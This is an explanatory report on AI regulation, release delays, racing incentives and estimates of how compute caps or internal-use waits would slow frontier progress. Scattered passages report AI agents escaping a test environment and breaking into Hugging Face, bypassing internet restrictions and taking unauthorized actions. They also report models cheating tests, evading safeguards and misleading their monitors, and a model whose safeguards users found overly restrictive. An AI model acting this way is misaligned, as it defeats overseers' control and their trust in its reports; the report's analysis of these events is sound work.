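California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The largest companies must also publish their procedures for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on what such laws should do but differ on definitions and which models to cover. Companies can do most of the required work while they prepare a launch, so these laws probably delay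 releases less than the June restrictions did.

However, the security rules will apply to many more models. In April 2025, the public could use about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and two trained with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts both counts for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
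|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast assumes that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. It estimates how much of that compute companies will use to train released models, then divides this amount among large and small models according to past patterns. The true number of models could be higher, because the database contains mainly well-known ones. But some of the models the forecast counts may fall outside the laws, for instance because nobody sells them in the EU.

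The number of models covered rises because the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will be ten times the size of today's in about 20 months. A threshold that rises with the largest run avoids this. If it were set at a tenth of the largest run so far, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year in Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

Better algorithms create the opposite problem. If they get three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^25 in about 25 months. By then, a fixed compute threshold would cover many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones. The June order avoids this by measuring cyber ability directly. But if officials leave its threshold unchanged, more models will cross it too, and reviews could take longer unless the government hires more reviewers.

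### How much a release delay costs

In an invented example, a new model would add $2 billion a month to a company's sales, but the company has to delay its release by 18 days. It loses

$2 billion × 18/30 = $1.2 billion.

For the same model, a 14-day government review would cost about $0.9 billion, a 30-day review $2 billion and a 90-day review $6 billion, so the length of the review was worth arguing about.

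The calculation assumes that the company never recovers the lost sales and that the model sells as well on its first day as it does later, though most new products start more slowly. If the model's successor still arrives on its original date, the company loses 18 days at the end of the model's life, when it may be earning the most, and the loss exceeds $1.2 billion. If the successor is also late, much of the income is only delayed.

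The company also saves some computing costs while it waits. By Tom's Hardware's earlier estimate of Anthropic's compute use, serving customers costs at most 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, forgoing $1.2 billion of sales frees at most $180 million worth of computing power, which the company can use for research.

The remaining loss of $1.2 billion is large, but it has little effect on training. It equals about 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and 1.7% of the $70.7 billion the company must pay for computing over the following year. If Anthropic had to cut its compute by the full 1.7%, and compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, it would reach any given level of compute only four or five days late. It would probably not cut anything, because it has signed its contracts and holds large reserves.

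Repeated restrictions could do more damage by making customers and investors cautious. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn businesses that the review could delay their access to new capabilities. A sudden withdrawal could hurt a business even more than a delay if it has built its software around one model. Anthropic still raised a record sum on the stock market five months after its shutdown, though nobody knows how much it would have raised without the shutdown.

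### Why internal capability need not wait

A 30-day delay to a model's public release may barely delay the company's next internal advance, because the company can keep using the finished model internally.

Two of the 2026 measures restrict internal deployment as well as release, though people usually describe them as rules on release. The Commerce directive applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the White House framework limits staff access during the review. Delaying a release could also slow research if a company learns a lot from how customers use a model, or if its best engineers have to spend weeks improving the safeguards. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them for the June restrictions.

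### Products that companies have already changed

Companies now offer some models in pairs that have the same or similar abilities but different safeguards and customers. Mythos 5 went to approved organisations, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to selected users, and its public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses requests that are allowed for a small group of testers. This is a cheap way to adapt because a company does not have to pay for a separate frontier training run for each group.

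Many users complained that Fable's safeguards made it refuse too much, according to Anthropic. The company also adopted a policy of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it acknowledged hurt it with customers. The safeguards did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department, so other companies may doubt that releasing a safer public version would protect them.

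Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview in April, so the June restrictions cannot have created this practice. The practice is better evidence of how companies respond to a dangerous capability than to a government rule. The order made it more official by giving the government a part in choosing who gets early access.

Anthropic also started Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme offering early access to Mythos Preview, before Trump signed the order. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute repairs. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such programmes give companies some customers for a model they cannot sell openly, though 200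 organisations are a small market compared with the general public.

### Effects that are still conjecture

A capability threshold gives companies a reason to build cheaper models that stay just below it, because a model that needs no review can go on sale at once. Sources told Axios that the White House framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Several recent releases fit this idea. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol beside GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released a small model, Hydrogen, and a larger one, Neon.

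Companies were selling smaller versions of their models long before the order, because smaller models cost less to run and computing power is scarce. If the rules have changed what companies build, many public models should score just below the threshold. Outsiders cannot check this because the threshold is classified.

A company may also lose less revenue by restricting its strongest model than the model's test scores suggest. In *AI #197*, Zvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful in many ways than its predecessors, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. He is only one user, but if many customers share his preference, a company can withhold its most capable model and still sell most of what they want.

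The evidence for a gap between internal and public models is stronger, although the cause of the gap is uncertain. The employees who described it to Mills were worried mainly about control. Models trained by trial and error and rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on the tests and bypass safeguards. The most advanced ones also give misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Both companies would therefore have reasons to hold models back even if the government dropped its review.

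A forecaster who sees only public models can roughly correct for their lag behind internal ones. Suppose the best public model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and this time horizon doubles every four months. The best internal model would then have a horizon of about 19 hours if public models are one month behind, or about 45 hours if they are six months behind.

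## Why competing companies hold back or press on

The restrictions of June 2026 delayed sales, but no American law yet limits how fast a company may train its next model. Companies set their own pace, and how much one loses by slowing down depends on whether its rivals slow down too. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety work, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused or postponed training anyway.

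### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this problem mathematically. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

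A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team gains a lot by taking fewer safety precautions when µ is small.

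The authors look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when

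s = µ ÷ (2e).

With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

Both teams would prefer a safer race. At a safety level of 0.5, each team wins half the time and half of its victories turn out well, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both moved to 0.9, the payoff would rise to 0.45. But a team that moved to 0.9 alone would win only 18% of the time, and its payoff would fall to 0.16. Even if both promised to stay at 0.9, a team that secretly dropped to 0.7 could raise its payoff to about 0.48. The teams therefore need a rule that binds both and a way to check that both obey it.

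The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and reducing hostility between them always makes it safer, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects and building trust. But adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

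The effect of information is more surprising. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress. When everyone knows everything, the best team always wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. If Δ is its lead in capability, the runner-up can catch up by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, and this is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, its payoff from losing. The leader therefore chooses

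s = Δ ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it takes so few precautions that a disaster is 80% likely. The leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows.

### Where the model may be too pessimistic

In the model, caution only slows a team down, but in the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, it also attracts recruits. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them.

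The model can include this effect by assuming that each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, because careful companies attract better staff. In the first two-team example, the equilibrium level of safety then doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the risk of disaster disappears. The real benefit could be much smaller. Amodei is the only witness to most of these conversations, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. thezvi also objects that Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads.

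The model also has a single winner and a single disaster that ends the game, but in 2026 AI companies survived accidents that they could learn from. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's findings in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). An accident like this shows every company what a more capable system might do.

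None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in front for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that can recover from second place has less reason to gamble. But companies may not expect recovery to remain possible. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the first company to automate AI research pulls permanently ahead, the 2013 model is a better guide than the current market.

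### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's behaviour in February fits the model closely. It acted like a team that would raise its own safety level only if its rival did the same. Its earlier safety policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls, but Firstpost reports that the third version dropped this requirement. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

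Anthropic still held models back after dropping the promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Amodei said the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The leader in the model does the same when it gives up part of its lead to be cautious. Holding back a finished model is also easier than stopping the training of the next one, because the company can keep using the finished model internally.

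### The pauses after Hugging Face

After the July attack, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that followed, although the attack alone could explain them.

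OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassigned teams could return to their old work only after meeting certain security criteria.

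On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and more capable agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the risks, but that researchers could now learn much more from them and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

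Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

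Altman explained his position at greater length two days after the essay. He wrote that progress should be slower than it could be and that no competition between American companies should justify recklessness, but that pacing did not mean stopping. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) also quotes him saying that safeguards such as monitoring have significant costs. He wanted companies to do what they could themselves first, and thought they most needed government help with international coordination.

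On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions, and the company then suspended other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later described the pause as having a "real competitive cost", without giving a figure.

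Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to safety concerns that OpenAI researchers had raised. Exame cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse in safety tests.

The OpenAI decisions are weak evidence that a company will give up profit for safety. OpenAI stopped systems that were already behaving badly, and a company has ordinary business reasons not to sell a product that goes beyond its instructions. The decisions do show that companies can stop quickly once the danger is visible.

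### The delay announced on 30 November

Amodei said that Anthropic was postponing pretraining by six weeks to meet a higher standard of safety, and that no incident or credible concern had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

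Anthropic also paused the general release of some newer models and described its delays as "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but exempts safety, security and alignment research. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

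Anthropic used part of the time to move staff and secure its computing systems. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run finished models. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, are now following them. Anthropic has also put its most sensitive training and models on highly restricted computing clusters, which should make them harder to steal. This protects the computing power used for frontier work but does not shift any of it to safety research.

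Anthropic told investors in a prospectus on 26 October that it was delaying a new model's pretraining for more than a month. The blog Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knew the original start date. But it accepts that Anthropic did move something, because investors could sue over a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic still kept releasing the products that earned it money, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

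Six weeks is much less than the year or two that Amodei wants for the whole industry. He also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic's own wait is about a fifth as long. A company that expected no harm from slowing down alone would have less reason to put off the rest of the slowdown until a law bound its rivals.

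### Commercial reasons for caution

The 2013 model leaves out lawsuits, which give companies a reason to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that it may lack adequate insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If an accident did damage worth several times Anthropic's assets, the company would pay only a fraction of the cost, so liability deters moderate harms better than catastrophic ones.

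Customers and employees can punish a careless company more quickly than a court can, by leaving for a rival. Employees have some power, as the open letter suggests, because only a few thousand people can do this work.

Companies also worry about each other's accidents. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that an incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Because competitors share the damage, a careless company has less reason to change, and a careful one has a strong reason to want rules for its rivals.

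### Commercial reasons to keep going

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. The same article cites Epoch AI's estimate that models anyone can download trail the best proprietary ones by only about four months. If a six-week delay in training set back Anthropic's next model by six weeks, and other developers kept their pace, its lead over these free models would shrink to about two and a half months. Anthropic must also pay for the computing capacity it has ordered even if it slows down.

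Falling prices add to the pressure to release new models, because a company that delays its next model has to sell its current one for less each month. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

Shareholders may matter less than these pressures. thezvi reports that a special class of share lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, so investors who want faster growth cannot easily replace them. Those investors can sell their shares, but the stock rose 15.9% on 30 November. The rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, because they had known about it for a month and, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy shares that day for Anthropic's addition to MSCI's global indexes.

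### Whom the proposed rules would protect

Critics have long accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, or shaping rules to protect itself from competitors. In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of doing this through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger. Sincere belief does not rule out regulatory capture, however, because a rule can protect both the public and its author's profits.

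The timing of Anthropic's June call for an industry slowdown has made people suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public days earlier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, and he does not want the leading company to set the pace.

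The details of the proposals are better evidence of motive than their timing. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. In passages thezvi quotes, he also opposes having Congress override stricter state laws or shield companies that follow the rules from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for both.

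A speed limit's effect on competition depends on its form. A company with a three-month lead keeps it if every company has to wait 90 days after each new model, but loses it in three months if they all have to stop at the same level of capability. Amodei wants waiting periods, but he would also block models above certain thresholds until safety improves, which could end Anthropic's lead.

The charge of self-interest is stronger for policies that affect foreign and cheaper rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports export controls on chips and measures against distillation. He has security reasons for both, but these policies would also hinder Chinese developers, one of which sells a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

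### The White House accord and competition law

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It does not limit how fast companies may advance, so it leaves the incentive to race in place.

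Auditors could still help by letting companies see whether their rivals are keeping their promises. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This information differs from the kind that increases danger in the 2013 model, where teams learn about each other's capabilities but not their precautions. However, thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

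OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that companies cap their models' capabilities at a common level until they can monitor them better. He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is hard to compare between companies because they test on different text. Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November, but Diario TI notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to companies that exceeded it.

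Competition law makes such an agreement risky. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce or sell, and an agreement to delay better models could resemble a cartel. The companies could also profit from the delay. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures in Yeni Şafak, and customers might miss out on further cuts if new models arrived less often. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

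A company takes much less legal risk when it pauses on its own or publicly adopts the same safety practice as a rival, as OpenAI did with embedded evaluators, than when it agrees with rivals on a release date or a maximum capability. It is uncertain how far a court would accept safety as a justification for such an agreement, so OpenAI's plan for an agreement between laboratories probably needs the government's approval. Anthropic's plan for a law avoids this problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

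## How much limits on training and internal use would delay progress

OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily in 2026 and could end their pauses at any time. Researchers have since proposed limits that a government could impose on every company, and some have estimated how long these would delay progress. The estimates range from a few weeks to more than a year, mainly because the proposed rules restrict different inputs to AI research.

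### Which input each rule restricts

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three ways to slow AI development. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into better models. Safety gates stop development until a company meets a standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. If nobody has prepared them, he expects politicians alarmed by the speed of AI to do something cruder, such as shutting down a company or two. Input limits get the most attention because compute is easy to measure, though Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily.

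In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options: a temporary halt, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a legal limit on the risk a company may create. The delay from a risk limit depends on what assessors conclude about each company, so nobody can calculate it in advance. The other options restrict inputs, as does a later proposal to limit chip production to chips that can run models but not train them.

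| Rule | What it restricts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All work on more capable models | Serving customers with existing models |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments, training runs and AI researchers | The same work on a smaller scale |
| Wait before internal use | The help that new models give to research | Training and experiments at full scale |
| Inference-only chips | The supply of new chips for training | Training on older chips until they wear out |

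### A temporary halt

During a halt, companies could use their compute only to run finished models (*inference*) for outside customers. The AI Futures Project would start with this rule because it needs almost no preparation. The rule is also fairly simple to check, since any other use of the chips violates it.

A six-month halt would delay later capabilities by less than six months, because it would not stop all progress. Companies could prepare training data before the halt and use it afterwards, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

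Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree largely about whether the extra year or two that Amodei wants would be enough to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks making it safe will take many years, in which case a short halt would be useful mainly because it might lead to an international agreement.

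### How a cap on research compute would work

A cap lets research continue with a smaller share of a company's chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed version, in which companies would first disclose how they use their compute and then move some of it away from research that makes AI more capable.

Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Because one new chip can do the work of several old ones, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers would then classify each job. Capability research includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, any work that internal AI systems do for these purposes, and safety research that makes models more capable as a side effect.

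The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability research. An independent auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where misreporting carries penalties, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in their financial accounts.

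Their example shows a company before and after it moves compute out of capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer traffic that the company later uses for training. If that traffic counts as capability work, the total falls from 66% to 20%, so a 15% cap would be somewhat stricter than the example.

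### What a cap costs the companies

In this example, most of the compute moved out of research goes to paying customers. The company can serve them with 2.7 times as much compute as before without adding chips. Its revenue would rise unless the price per unit of compute fell by more than 63%.

Anthropic, for instance, needs revenue of nearly twice its October run rate to break even on its fixed commitments through 2030. If it divided its compute as in the example and sold all of it, it could earn that much even if prices were almost a third lower. If a halt left the chips idle, Anthropic would earn nothing from them and still owe the payments.

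The benefit would shrink over time because customers pay most for new models, and a capped company would produce fewer of them. Prices could also fall substantially if every American company moved a third of its compute to customers at once. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that limits of this kind would cost American companies some revenue, which Chinese companies would not necessarily gain.

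A cap would also affect some companies more than others. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its compute from research to inference. Leicht adds that cynics could point out that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company in that position gives up little by accepting a cap, much less than a company whose lead depends on research.

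### How long a 15% cap would delay progress

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion* by a year. They use the term for a period of extremely fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and that governments should therefore use the year to set up something more lasting.

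Any estimate of this kind depends on how much less progress a company makes with less compute, and on how soon the explosion would come without a cap. The simplest assumption is that the rate of progress is proportional to research compute raised to a power p:

slowdown = (old share ÷ new share)^p.

Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% leaves a company with 4.3 times less compute for research. Progress that would have taken 12 months then takes as long as this:

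| p | Slowdown | Time for 12 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | About 18.5 months |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | About 25 months |

At p = 0.5, a company cut to a tenth of its compute would still work about a third as fast as before, and at p = 0.3 it would work half as fast. Nobody has measured p well, as Whitfill and Wu's contradictory results show.

The one-year estimate fits p = 0.5 if the explosion would otherwise come about a year after the cap begins. If it would otherwise come six months after the cap begins, the cap would have to slow progress threefold to delay it by a year, which requires p to be about 0.76. If it would otherwise come after two years, p = 0.28 would be enough for the same delay.

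### A model with ten times less compute

The power law treats research as a single activity, but a company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, runs fewer AI researchers, and takes longer to train a model with the algorithms it has found. A modified version of the AI Futures Model includes all three effects by treating AI progress as one continuous training run.

Let X be the effective compute that has gone into a company's best model so far. Let T be the computing power it now devotes to training, and A its algorithmic efficiency. In each moment, the company adds T × A to X, so

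growth of X = T × A ÷ X.

Algorithms improve much as in the earlier models, with λ for the gain from more compute and β for the growing difficulty of discoveries:

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) × (research compute)^λ.

Suppose all the company's research and training compute is cut to a tenth and held there. X immediately grows at a tenth of its old rate. But the algorithms keep improving faster than X grows, so T × A ÷ X starts to rise again. This ratio stops changing when X and A grow at the same rate.

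To find the lasting slowdown, N, compare the company with an identical one that freezes its compute without cutting it, at the moment when each has reached the same X. The restricted company is growing N times more slowly on a tenth of the training compute. By the first equation, its algorithms must then be 10/N times as efficient as the other company's. It has already made more of the easy discoveries, which slows its research by a factor of (10/N)^β, on top of the factor of 10^λ from having less compute. Therefore

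N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β,

which gives

N = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β)).

If discoveries don't become harder (β = 0), the slowdown N comes only from the loss of research effort and equals 10^λ. If they become harder very quickly, the company can't make up for missing chips with better algorithms, and N approaches 10. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.63, which keeps λ/β at the 0.95 estimated for OpenAI, N is about 5.7.

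Simulations across the full range of parameters give a median slowdown factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before an automated coder exists, the median is closer to five. The main uncertainties are how fast algorithms are improving now and how much research depends on compute for experiments, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The real slowdown may be larger than the model estimates, because developers sometimes train a new model from scratch, and a company with a tenth of the chips would find this much harder than extending an existing run.

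A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut corresponds to p = 0.78 in the simpler formula. At that value, a cap that cut research from 64% to 15% of compute would stretch 12 months of progress to about 37, a delay of just over two years. At the ends of the interval, the same progress would take 26 or 45 months. These delays are longer than Dean and Larsen's estimate, but the simulations also hold a company's total compute fixed, while a cap on the *share* lets research compute grow as the total grows.

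If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, a research share capped at 15% will provide as much compute as the original 64% did after about twelve and a half months. From then on, the company has as much research compute as it would have had about a year earlier without the cap. If compute alone drove steady progress, capabilities would eventually run about a year late, and the delay would stop growing. To lengthen the delay, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

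A cap on the absolute amount of compute would have a much larger effect. With parameters that otherwise predict an automated coder in 2030, the AI Futures Model predicts one in 2039 if compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models a gradual slowdown that falls between these cases, with compute still growing but more slowly.

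### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Making a company wait before using new models internally limits how much AI can contribute to its research, but doesn't restrict its chips. Amodei's proposed law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it substantially. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

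Lifland has estimated the effect of the shorter waits on two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it might not cover a series of small improvements. The 14-day figures assume a company keeps up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

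A simple calculation gives similar results. Suppose AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and its contribution, the extra 0.7, doubles every five months. If researchers have to wait three months to use each new model, AI's contribution falls to 0.46, its level three months earlier. Progress is then 14% slower, and a milestone a year away arrives about two months late. If AI's contribution doubled every two and a half months instead, the same wait would slow progress by 23%.

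A required wait before companies use a new model for their own research would hardly delay progress unless AI improves itself quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make waits acceptable to people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen. A fixed cap on the research share, by contrast, would cause most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. A wait could also reverse the usual order of release, because companies could sell a new model to the public before they were allowed to use it for research.

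In Lifland's model, Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by six weeks causes a much smaller delay. The decision pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Research continues during the postponement, so a forecaster who added the full six weeks to a date would probably greatly overestimate the delay.

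### Chips that can run models but not train them

Rules on compute use would depend on continual auditing. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by a group of researchers, proposes building the limit into the chips instead. Under an international agreement, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips designed for inference. They would permanently build an approved model into the circuits of some of these chips.

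The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it buys its mirrors from a single German firm. During a pause, companies could still sell access to approved models. Chips built for one model would also become more profitable, because better models would no longer make them obsolete so quickly.

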